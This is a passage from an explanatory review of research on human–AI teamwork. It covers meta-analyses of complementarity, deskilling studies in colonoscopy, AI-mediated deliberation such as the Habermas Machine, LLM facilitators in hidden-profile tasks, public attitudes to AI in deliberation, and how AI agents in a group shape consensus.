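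Everyone in the experiment saw some AI advice, so the experiment cannot show how accurate buyers were on their own or how much they could have contributed under a better procedure.

### What reviews of many experiments find

The best-known review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly with AI that predates today's language models. The same researchers have since published an update on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (2026). Both give results as Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples. A positive figure means that people and AI together did better than the comparison.

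| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Whichever was better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually do better with AI than without it, but the combination usually falls short of complementarity, which would require it to outperform the better of the two working alone. This is a demanding standard, since an organisation can only pick the better of the two if it has tested both.

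Across all the experiments in the 2024 review, people and AI together did better than either alone where people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, included in the review, shows both patterns. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People were right about the reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less than the AI alone. They identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

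If that pattern holds, more tasks will become like the hotel-review task as AI improves. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23, which gave some reason to hope that newer designs would escape the pattern. But the 2026 review, with almost entirely different studies, again found a loss. The two reviews' confidence intervals overlap (−0.39 to −0.07 in the 2024 review and −0.52 to −0.18 in the 2026 review), so the newer result does not show that the loss has grown.

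The newer average warrants some caution. Vaccaro and colleagues collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 include a test of the AI alone, and the results vary widely. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. The review also excludes work that has not been peer reviewed, so it will tend to lag behind the newest models.

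#### Divide the work or check the answer

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after the AI gave its input. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. In the 2026 review, some division of labour was associated with better results on both comparisons. This fits the DeepMind findings, though experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

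Trials of AI support for doctors have had mixed results. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. By contrast, in a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 105,000 women, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading by two people, and had 44% less reading to do.

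Sánchez suggests that the difference arises because some AI answers are easier to check than others. A reader can look again at the spot the AI has marked, but a physician checking a diagnosis has to repeat most of the reasoning. Neither trial tested this explanation. The Swedish comparison was also with people working without AI, so it shows that AI helps readers but not whether readers improve on the AI.

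#### Feedback and conversation

Some of the disappointing results may come from experiments that give participants little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found this problem in most of them. When people received explanations and also found out whether their decisions had been right, the combination tended to beat either the person or the AI alone. When they received explanations without feedback, it tended to do worse than the better of the two. This could help explain why, in Raees and Papangelis's review of appropriate reliance, interventions helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six.

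Feedback is easy to give in an experiment with known answers. But a town that closes its main street because of a traffic forecast will wait months to learn whether the forecast was right, and may never learn what would have happened if the street had stayed open. The people who review the town's forecasts could still practise on old ones whose outcomes are known.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), a study of 667 users, found a more encouraging result for conversation. People with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, and people also improved on questions that their AI could not solve by itself. The worked example above cannot produce that improvement, because it assumes that either the person or the AI already has the right answer and someone has to choose between their answers. In a conversation, a partial answer from the AI may supply the step a person was missing. Both models in the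 study, GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1 8B, are now old, and a stronger AI would leave fewer questions where a person could improve on its answer.

### Does judgement get worse when people use it less?

Dividing cases by confidence helps only while people are more accurate than the AI on the cases they receive. In the example of 1,000 claims, if people's accuracy on the doubtful cases fell by six percentage points, the gain would shrink from 20 extra right answers to 8. A fall of ten points would eliminate the gain.

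Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, argue that trainee surgeons are most at risk. A trainee who sees the AI's fracture classification and treatment plan first may become good at checking answers without learning to produce them. The trainee also lacks the years of earlier cases that an experienced surgeon can compare the plan with. Vaishya and Vaish propose regular "AI-off" assessments, much as pilots have to keep practising manual flight. Their paper is an editorial, though, and the best evidence on whether skills fade comes from colonoscopy.

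During a colonoscopy, AI can mark suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres, where 19 experienced doctors started using such a system in some of their procedures. In the three months before, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

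Loss of skill is one explanation, but the study was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. Busier doctors may have missed more, and the patients may also have differed. Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection in unassisted procedures (quoted by HMP Global Learning Network).

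A later Norwegian trial found no such fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
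|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, the results before and after AI use were almost the same. But the trial cannot rule out a loss like the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice over roughly two years, which could hide some loss, and two of them did fewer than 20 procedures in the last phase.

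The studies also measured different situations, since the Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would not help people who share cases with an AI permanently, because their position is closer to that of the Polish doctors.

There is also some evidence that AI can help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at the work of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later did better in independent colonoscopies. With so few doctors, talent or teaching could explain the difference.

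Together, these studies make loss of skill a reasonable worry but do not establish it. They also concern spotting something on a screen, which depends on vigilance. Weighing an argument is a different skill, and it could fade faster, more slowly or not at all.

As a low-effort precaution, a town could also give people a random sample of the AI's confident cases without showing them its verdicts. This would keep people in practice on ordinary cases, could reveal errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, and would test whether the AI is still as accurate when it is confident. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy on confident cases from 95% to 90%, the town would need about 185 such cases and a reliable way of establishing the right answers.

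### Questions that accuracy cannot settle

All these comparisons need an answer key. Jain and colleagues took theirs from three trained fact-checkers per sentence, and Mishra and colleagues asked three car experts. Such a key means less as questions become less factual. The DeepMind raters already faced a borderline case, because they were told to count an opinion as accurate if it was reasonable and widely held. By that rule, the accuracy of "Town centres are nicer without cars" could vary from town to town, depending on how many people agreed with it.

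Suppose the five people discussing their main street ask the fact-checker whether to close it, and it answers yes in 48 of 50 runs. Researchers can test whether such agreement usually means a right answer on factual claims, but they have nothing to test it against here, so the agreement shows only that the model is consistent. Majority voting among the raters raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6% by cancelling out individual mistakes. A four-to-one vote among the residents would not do the same, because the outvoted shopkeeper has not made a mistake.

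An AI could still accurately predict something related, such as how each resident would vote. But even if it were right about 95 residents in 100, the council would have no authority to skip the vote. Residents might change their minds after hearing the shopkeeper, and replacing the vote with a prediction of their present views would take that chance away. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate about their own preferences. That is a reason to ask residents what they want, but it doesn't settle whether they should have a vote, because a council could ask them and then decide as it liked.

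Even if the five leave the traffic claims to the AI and keep the value judgements for themselves, the factual part still involves values, because a simple accuracy score treats every error alike. A false claim that fire engines can still get through matters far more than a false claim about the number of benches. Residents who care about that difference might not choose the confidence threshold that gives the most right answers. They might want a person to check every claim about fire access, even when the AI is 95% confident, and accept that other claims will get less attention.

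## What happens when an AI runs the discussion?

An AI mediator drafts statements for a group to accept, while an AI facilitator prompts people as they talk. In the main experiments on both, groups helped by the AI agreed more by the end. Groups with a facilitator also made more right decisions, but most of that gain came from more groups reaching agreement, and it is unclear how much their members' judgment improved. People who have used such systems mostly rate them well, while people who have only read about them are less willing to join.

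### The Habermas Machine, step by step

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built on language models that are now outdated. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 participants. They worked in groups of up to five, and a round on one question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each participant reads a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and writes a short paragraph giving a position and the reasons for it.
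2. The machine drafts several group statements meant to express what the participants have in common. Participants rank them, and the statement with the best combined ranking wins.
3. Each participant writes a critique of the winning statement, saying what they would change.
4. The machine drafts revised statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. Participants rank these too.
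5. Participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

In a virtual citizens' assembly held later in the research, participants saw four statements at a time and worked through three questions per session, according to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026).

Before participants see any statement, the machine holds a simulated vote. One language model writes many candidate statements, for example 32. Another model reads each participant's paragraph and predicts how much that person would agree with each candidate, which gives a ranking for every participant. The machine then combines the rankings by the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. A candidate that beats every other candidate wins. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares chains of victories, measuring the strength of each chain by its narrowest win.

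Suppose the machine predicts these rankings for the five people discussing their main street:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cyclists | Close it all day | Close it after eleven | Leave it open |
| Two drivers | Leave it open | Close it after eleven | Close it all day |
| The Owl | Close it after eleven | Leave it open | Close it all day |

Closing the street after eleven beats each alternative by three votes to two, although only the Owl ranks it first. But if the model misread the Owl's paragraph and predicted the cyclists' ranking for it, closing the street all day would win, and the group might never see the compromise.

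The quality of the predictions therefore matters a lot. When Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that the simulated vote did the most to make the statements popular. The small model they trained on people's rankings predicted those rankings better than a much larger general-purpose model of the time.

### What the mediator achieved

Participants rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. Positive News' *AI mediation tool could help people find common ground* reports that they preferred the AI's statements 56% of the time, a modest advantage over the 50% expected if they had no preference. The human mediators were people playing the role, so the result does not show that the AI is better than an experienced professional. The AI was much faster, taking seconds rather than minutes.

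Tessler and colleagues report that mediation left groups less divided than before, while simply sharing opinions did not. This suggests that reading other people's views was not enough to bring a group together. The critiques also helped, as revised statements won more approval than first drafts even after the researchers accounted for the extra time and effort participants put in.

The critiques also shifted influence towards minorities. The machine's first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, but its revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than that. Some organisers would welcome this as protection for people who are easily outvoted, while others would object that it treats members unequally. The method of combining rankings is a separate part of the system, so an organiser could openly adjust it to favour either idea of fairness.

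### What its developers have proposed and built since

In their 2026 defence of AI mediation, Tessler and colleagues describe how an AI mediator might handle a discussion among 1,000 residents. It would divide them into 100 virtual tables of ten and draft a statement for each table. It would then look for agreement among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. A resident could compare one table's statement with the ten opinions behind it, which nobody could do with 1,000 opinions at once. The researchers have not tested this design, and they warn that an AI built to win approval from a large, diverse group may produce short, bland statements.

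Michiel Bakker, one of the machine's developers, has since helped to build Habermolt, the platform where AI agents deliberate for absent users. The agents both write and rank the candidate statements. Low and colleagues used ten Habermolt deliberations to compare this method with nine others, and had two AI models judge the results. Habermolt's method represented users' views best, but its statements scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how ready they were to put into practice. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

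Low and colleagues conclude that a statement has to give up some precision to represent everyone. This is plausible, because naming a deadline or a budget gives people something to reject. But their two model judges differed sharply on the specific statements. One rated them more representative of users than a plain summary in only 26% of clear-cut comparisons, and the other did so in 87%. If the second judge is right, specific statements lose little in representation. The users themselves could judge this better than either model.

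### Agreement without respect or trust

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra doubts, as DemocracyNext does, that the Habermas Machine's process counts as deliberation. The 2024 experiments measured whether people endorsed a statement and whether their views moved closer together, but not whether they came to respect, trust or feel empathy for one another. Sætra thinks much of deliberation's democratic value comes from the friction of a real argument, because anger or hurt can reveal what somebody cares about. When that friction is missing, a group may find wording that everyone can accept without addressing the underlying conflict. Sætra also worries that people will examine a statement less critically because they regard the AI that wrote it as neutral.

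Tessler and colleagues reply that the importance of trust and empathy depends on the purpose of the discussion. Neighbours trying to end a feud need to trust each other, while a committee agreeing on a text may not. They think experiments are still needed to show whether such bonds are necessary for a good proposal or for people to accept it later. Keeping participants apart may also help them write more honestly, because nobody can judge them for what they write.

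They also cite surveys from the 2024 experiments, in which participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and liked the process. This answers part of the criticism, because learning why someone disagrees with you is a step towards respecting them. But a participant could learn all the arguments for keeping a street open and still think drivers are selfish. Researchers could ask participants before and after the session how much they trust and respect people on the other side, and compare the results for the Habermas Machine with those for an ordinary group chat.

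Another objection is that consensus should not be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) describes the philosopher Alessandro Volpe's argument that Jürgen Habermas, after whom DeepMind named the machine, did not think deliberation should be structured to produce consensus. Tessler and colleagues use a broader idea of common ground, which could include a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. Such a statement would suit the main street case, because a council needs to know that everyone accepts the need for deliveries and that they disagree about cars. The machine can draft it, but if the group votes for the most agreeable wording, the clause about the disagreement may be lost.

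### The hidden-profile task

When an AI facilitates a discussion, people still do the talking. To test whether the AI helps them decide, researchers need a question that has a right answer and that no group member can reliably answer alone. Psychologists have used this kind of question, called a hidden-profile task, since the 1980s. Each member receives some information that everyone has and some that nobody else has, and the group can confidently identify the best option only by pooling it. Groups often fail because they keep discussing what everyone already knows.

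In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave such a task to 138 groups of three. The members had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. They were told that the right candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings across ten attributes, such as teaching and publications. Everyone saw four of the attributes, and each member also saw two that the others did not. The table shows how many exceptional ratings each member could see.

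| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | **3** | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | **3** | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | **3** |
| All the information together | **4** | 3 | 3 |

Each member therefore began with a reason to prefer a different candidate. Before starting, participants had to pass one check on the fact that members might hold different information and another on how to identify the right candidate. They recorded a first choice, then discussed the candidates in a text chat for at least five minutes with their own information sheet still in view. Each member then voted alone, and each received a $1.50 bonus if all three had voted for the right candidate.

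### How the facilitator decided when to speak

A third of the groups had no facilitator. In another third, each member had an AI facilitator whose messages nobody else could see. In each of the remaining groups, the members shared one facilitator, which wrote to everyone.

Every ten seconds, the system checked the chat for new messages. If it found any, one copy of GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much they would help at that moment:

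- **A summary** scored higher when the group was discussing several things at once or repeating itself.
- **A nudge** scored higher when a member had been silent for eight to ten lines or had not mentioned any specific attribute.
- **A devil's advocate message**, which makes the case for another candidate, scored higher when everyone agreed quickly without raising objections.

Scores fell if the facilitator had recently done the same thing. If the highest score was above 70, another copy of GPT-5 wrote a message of fewer than 75 words. If somebody posted in the meantime, the system discarded the message and started again, so that the facilitator would not interrupt with an outdated comment.

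The facilitator didn't know the candidates' ratings, so it could not simply recommend A. But it had two advantages that a town hall facilitator would lack. The instructions for the shared version listed which member held which kind of information, so the facilitator could direct its nudges accordingly. The summaries also listed how many exceptional ratings the group had mentioned for each candidate, and the right candidate was the one with the most such ratings. Almost every participant with a facilitator received at least one summary.

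### Better judgement or more agreement?

Of the 46 groups without a facilitator, 15 (32.6%) unanimously chose the right candidate. With each of the two forms of facilitation, 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) did. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.009 for both forms combined), but its exact size is uncertain because there were few groups.

A group succeeded only if all three members voted for A, so a facilitator could raise the success rate by improving people's judgement or by getting more of them to agree. Agreement did rise. The odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues report for unanimous votes imply the following numbers of groups:

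| | No facilitator | Private | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Divided | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Share of unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

When groups agreed, they were right about as often with a facilitator as without one. If the facilitated groups that agreed had been right 65% of the time, like those without a facilitator, they would have made 24 or 25 right decisions instead of 26. By this estimate, more frequent agreement accounts for almost all of the gain.

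Facilitation added 14 or 15 unanimous groups, and the number of right decisions rose by 11. If the additional groups had chosen a candidate at random, only about five would have been right. The groups were therefore mostly converging on the better answer, so the increase in unanimity does not mean the AI merely pressured people to conform. It is still unclear how many members had already found that answer.

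The results for unanimous groups alone don't show whether facilitation made members much better at finding the right candidate, or whether many would have found it anyway and needed help persuading the last person. A group in which two members chose A counts as a failure, just like a group in which nobody did. Without a facilitator, between 33% and 66% of individual votes could have been right, depending on how the 23 divided groups voted. The range is 57% to 70% with private facilitation and 57% to 68% with the shared facilitator.

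Córdova and colleagues also checked the transcripts to see which members had enough information to choose A. They counted what each member knew at the start and every specific attribute that somebody mentioned in the chat.

| Right decisions, where | No facilitator | Private | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three members had enough information | 9 of 15 | 10 of 12 | 13 of 19 |
| At least one member did not | 6 of 31 | 16 of 34 | 13 of 27 |

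Most of the gain came from groups that had not fully pooled their information. With private facilitation, ten of the 11 additional right decisions came from these groups, and with the shared facilitator, seven did. Some members may have had good reasons that the count missed, since a message such as "A has three exceptionals" is useful evidence but doesn't name an attribute. Others may have given in to the member who had favoured A from the start, in which case the group was right partly because that member happened to hold the right sheet.

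The shared facilitator brought out more information. Groups mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six privately held facts about A, compared with 1.7 without a facilitator. Groups with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, an increase that could be due to chance, though they spent less of the discussion repeating what everyone knew. Both kinds of facilitator increased messages of agreement by almost 60%.

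The bonus also encouraged members to agree, because it required a unanimous vote and someone who doubted the group's choice had nothing to gain by holding out. In a real decision, a dissenting vote can prompt a hospital or a council to look again. Groups that unanimously chose a wrong candidate would give no such warning. The number of these groups rose from eight to 11 or 12, though an increase that small could be due to chance.

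The experiment therefore shows that a facilitator can help a group succeed at this task, and gives weaker evidence that it helps people reason. A follow-up could pay members for their own accuracy and report every individual vote. It could also give some groups only an automatic tally of exceptional ratings, to show how much of the gain came from the counting. The main street question has no such tally, and Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their facilitator helps when a question has no right answer. An organiser might then see only a rise in agreement, and could easily mistake it for success.

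### Private or shared messages

Private and shared facilitators led to the same number of right decisions, but participants rated the shared one higher on all eight questions about the facilitator. Seven of the differences were statistically significant. The largest difference was in whether participants felt they were collaborating with the facilitator (*d* = 0.44). Some members with private facilitators disliked that everyone received different messages.

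They had good reason to. If a shared facilitator's summary wrongly says that Member 1 rated B's teaching as exceptional, Member 1 can correct it immediately, but would never see the same mistake in a private message to Member 3. Private messages may still be kinder to someone who has been silent, since a public nudge shows the whole group who hasn't contributed. An organiser could send nudges privately and post summaries to the whole group, though Córdova and colleagues did not test that combination.

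Neither form of facilitation changed how people rated the discussion. Participants with a facilitator made better decisions than those without one, but the two groups gave similar answers about how well the conversation flowed, how well they had weighed the options and how demanding the task was.

### Would people come?

Participants in these experiments had already agreed to take part. *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a survey on how the prospect of AI affects that decision. The 1,850 respondents were adults in Germany, representative of the population by age, gender, region and education. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in an online deliberation, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or translating. The survey randomly assigned three of the tasks to AI and three to people, then asked how interested the respondent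 would be in taking part and how good they expected the process to be.

| | Task done by people | Task done by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interested in taking part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expected quality above the midpoint of the scale | 56.9% | 47.5% |

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this difference an "AI penalty". Respondents were especially wary of using AI to summarise and organise arguments, which experts tend to see as its most promising uses. They rated AI fact-checking about as highly as human fact-checking. Among those who showed no interest in at least one AI-run format, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13% said they preferred dealing with people.

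The penalty averaged 0.30 points on a seven-point scale of interest, but it depended on what people thought of AI. Each additional point of concern about AI's risks increased it by 0.13, so it would be about 0.56 for someone two points more worried than average and almost zero for someone two points less worried. It was also smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI or thought that it could develop humanlike qualities, such as a sense of humour. Experience of using AI slightly affected people's interest but not the quality they expected, and attitudes to technology in general affected neither.

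An average loss of seven percentage points may be manageable if an organiser can send more invitations. The larger problem is that the people who stay away would have different views from those who come. In an assembly on AI policy, for example, people worried about AI would be missing from the discussion that concerns them most. Organisers already balance assemblies by age and education. They could also ask about attitudes to AI on the registration form and balance those, but this would not help if worried people never opened the form.

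### Expectations and experience

These answers contrast with the ratings of people who have used such systems. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments usually liked the process. Tessler and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of Stanford's online platform, in which participants rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as those with human moderators. With either kind of moderator, participants agreed to a similar extent that the group had considered opposing arguments and that they had learned about people very different from themselves.

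This may be because experience reassures people, or because those who would have disliked an AI-run discussion never joined one. The Habermas Machine's developers trained it with volunteers from a crowd-sourcing platform, and Córdova and colleagues recruited through a similar one. Only 36 of the 414 participants in the Córdova study described their knowledge of AI as low or nonexistent. Participants in such studies also receive payment, and may tolerate an AI they would avoid if they were giving up a free evening.

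The questions differed as well. The German respondents judged a description that said little about how the AI worked, and each of them saw both AI and human versions, which may have drawn attention to the contrast. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments judged a session they had just completed. Someone could reasonably be reluctant to accept an invitation to an AI-run session and still be pleased with it afterward.

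Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest observing whether people accept a real invitation. A town could mention an AI facilitator in half of its invitation letters and a human one in the other half. If 5% of residents normally accept, and the AI reduces acceptance by the same proportion as in the survey, the town would need about 11,000 letters of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A survey after the meeting could show whether the people who had been worried about AI changed their minds.

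### Can people correct what an AI says about them?

Someone who accepts the invitation still has to trust the AI to represent their view fairly. In a Habermas Machine session, every participant writes a critique of the group statement and can object to it there. The machine also predicts how each participant would rank statements, and those predictions determine which statements participants read, but participants can't see or correct them. The Owl could notice the missing compromise and ask for it in a critique, but would not know that the machine had misread a paragraph.

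Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people these predictions so that they can correct them, or having the machine ask a question when a prediction is uncertain. Few people will want to check 32 predicted rankings, so the machine could ask a person only when a change in that person's ranking would produce a different winner. In the earlier example, one question to the Owl about whether to close the street all day would have been enough.

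Zaghouani proposes a fuller system of appeals, which nobody has tested. Participants could mark up to three clauses per round as misrepresenting them and briefly explain why. The AI would then offer two or three new wordings. If a fifth of the active participants objected to a statement, the group would have to reconsider it. Zaghouani gives the example of 200 people discussing transport, 12 of whom want vehicles that wheelchair users can board. The AI's draft mentions only "inclusive design". One of the 12 challenges the clause and chooses a wording that includes the vehicles.

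The system would also show which contributions influenced each clause. It would look for similar wording, then remove a contribution and generate the statement again to see whether the clause changed. Because a language model can produce different text from the same input, the system would have to repeat this test many times to separate a contribution's influence from chance. Zaghouani acknowledges that tracing clauses to people may make participants less frank, since others could find out who said what. That would weaken one of the main arguments for keeping participants apart.

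Letting people correct their AI agents may achieve little if they have to remember to do it. On Habermolt, users can edit, rewrite or withdraw anything their agent has said for them. A weekly email also shows each user the recent action that another AI model has flagged as most likely to misrepresent them. But Low and colleagues report that only eight of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform and had submitted an opinion ever revised one.

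The other 83 may have been satisfied, but there are signs that the agents did not always express their users' own views. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users resembled each other more than opinions based on an interview about the topic did. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. The comparison is rough, because users may share many views and only 33 opinions came from interviews, but it makes it doubtful that so few opinions needed correcting. A user's correction normally affects only what the agent writes in future, so similar mistakes in earlier deliberations remain until the user finds them.

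Habermolt's users are absent while their agents work, whereas people in a live session are already reading and responding, so an organiser can make checking the AI's summaries part of the protocol. Before the AI drafts anything for the group, it could show each member a one-sentence summary of their view and wait for them to confirm or change it. Some members would probably click through without reading. To estimate how many, researchers could put a deliberate mistake in some of the summaries, count how often people caught it, and correct any missed mistakes before the discussion began.

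## What happens when AI agents join as group members?

An AI member argues for a view and may even have a vote, whereas a facilitator keeps its opinions out of the discussion. In the experiments so far, people moved towards an answer when several AIs agreed on it, and in one experiment they did so about as readily when the answer was wrong. A single AI member changed how people argued more than what they decided. In many of these experiments, people either didn't know that a member was an AI or had to guess which one was, so the results may not hold for groups that know.

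### Three copies, three votes

Suppose a group has to judge a factual claim, such as whether closing the main street would slow down fire engines, and decides by majority vote. Each of three people is right 65% of the time. The group is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 = 0.2746 + 0.4436 ≈ 71.8%.

An AI that is right 75% of the time now replaces one of the three. The group is right when the AI is right and at least one person agrees with it, or when the AI is wrong and both people are right:

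0.75 × (1 − 0.35²) + 0.25 × 0.65² = 0.6581 + 0.1056 ≈ 76.4%.

Then two more copies of the AI join, and they always give the same answer as the first. The three copies have a majority of the five votes, so the group is right exactly when the AI is right, and the two people cannot change the result.

| Voters | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Three people | 71.8% |
| Two people and one AI | 76.4% |
| Two people and three identical copies of the AI | 75.0% |
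| Five people | 76.5% |
| Two people and three AIs whose mistakes are unrelated | 85.1% |

Five people, each less accurate than the AI, would do better than two people and three copies of the AI, because the extra copies add votes without adding information. Similarly, when one person and two AIs judge a debate, the second AI adds a vote but no information if the AIs always agree.

Except for the case of identical copies, these figures assume that voters make mistakes independently, so one voter being wrong doesn't make another more or less likely to be wrong. Real groups break this assumption in at least two ways. AIs that run on the same model, or on models with similar training data, tend to make the same mistakes. People may also adopt the AI's answer before they vote, and a person who always does so has the same effect on the vote as another copy of the AI. If both people in the group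 of three copied the AI half of the time, the group's accuracy would fall from 76.4% to 75.3%, barely better than the AI alone.

If the group were voting on whether to close the street at all, three copies would simply outvote the two residents.

### From three agents to eighteen

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied how people behave as agents fill more of a group's seats. They used a game with 24 players and no vote. In each of 40 rounds, the game paired players at random and showed everyone the same abstract figure, made of simple geometric pieces. Each partner described it in one sentence, then saw the other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. People earned more for closer matches, so a session could settle on a common description without anyone having chosen it.

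The researchers told people that their partners might be AI agents, but not how many were. The last column of the table gives the average similarity between players' final descriptions, where 1 means they all matched.

| Agents | Share of seats | People | Final similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 24 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 21 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 33.3% | 16 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 50% | 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 75% | 6 | 0.73 |

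Having a few agents in the group seemed to help people agree, while a larger minority of agents seemed to get in the way. With eighteen agents, the group agreed again, but on the kind of description the agents favored. The group with three agents settled on a picture-like description, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with eighteen settled on a list of parts, such as "triangle" and "square". People in the group with eighteen agents agreed less with their group's final description.

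Before the first exchange, the agents' descriptions already resembled one another more than people's did, a milder case of the identical copies in the voting example. The agents also changed their wording less from round to round.

#### Resistance and conformity

After the game, each person reviewed nine of their rounds, guessed whether the partner had been human or AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. On the five-point scale, willingness was 0.46 points lower when people believed the partner was an AI. It was 0.23 points higher for each standard deviation closer the description was to the group's average.

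People resisted what seemed to come from an AI and were drawn to what sounded like everyone else. These tendencies conflict while most players are human. As agents replace human players, the average description becomes more like the agents', so conforming to the group means conforming to the agents. With eighteen agents, the resistance disappeared and even reversed, though that finding rests on the ratings of six people.

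The whole comparison needs caution because one unusual session could produce a dip or a peak. Chen and colleagues recruited 127 people, but only 79 took part in the comparison of shares, and judging by their numbers, they ran a single session at each share. When they ran eight agents on a weaker model, final similarity was 0.73 instead of 0.53. They attribute this to the weaker model's less consistent wording, which is plausible, but sessions may also vary a lot.

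Conforming was also a sensible strategy in this game. In the session with eighteen agents, only five of a person's 23 possible partners were human, so writing like an agent was the way to earn money. Residents discussing a street have less reason to match an AI's opinion, and they care about the street more than players care about an abstract figure.

Chen and colleagues recommend keeping the share of agents low on deliberation platforms. This is a reasonable precaution, but the experiment does not establish a limit. In a group of five with one AI, the share is 20%, which falls between the shares in the sessions that agreed most and least.

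An organiser can also instruct the agents. When Chen and colleagues told eight agents to stick to their own wording, the group agreed less, but the agents had more influence on the ideas in the final description. When the researchers told the agents to imitate their partners, agreement did not change significantly and the agents' influence on those ideas fell.

### When several AIs agree

The description game had no right answer, so it can't show whether people follow agents that are wrong. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 260 people in Japan. Each person made 50 yes-or-no predictions about one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the other person again. They answered alone, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and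 answered again. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right exactly 70% of the time, and a language model put its reasons into words.

People with three advisers did better than people with one on incomes (73.7% compared with 70.6%) and on dates (medians of 68% and 64%). The two groups did not clearly differ on reoffending. People with five advisers did not do significantly better than people with one on any task.

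The next table shows how often people with three advisers switched to the majority's answer when their first answer differed from it.

| | All three agree and are right | All three agree and are wrong | One dissents, majority is right | One dissents, majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

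When one of the three advisers dissented, the other two had much less influence. But people then switched less often to both right and wrong answers, and they were little better at telling them apart than before. The percentages average individual rates, some of which probably rest on very few cases, so the small differences between right and wrong advice mean little.

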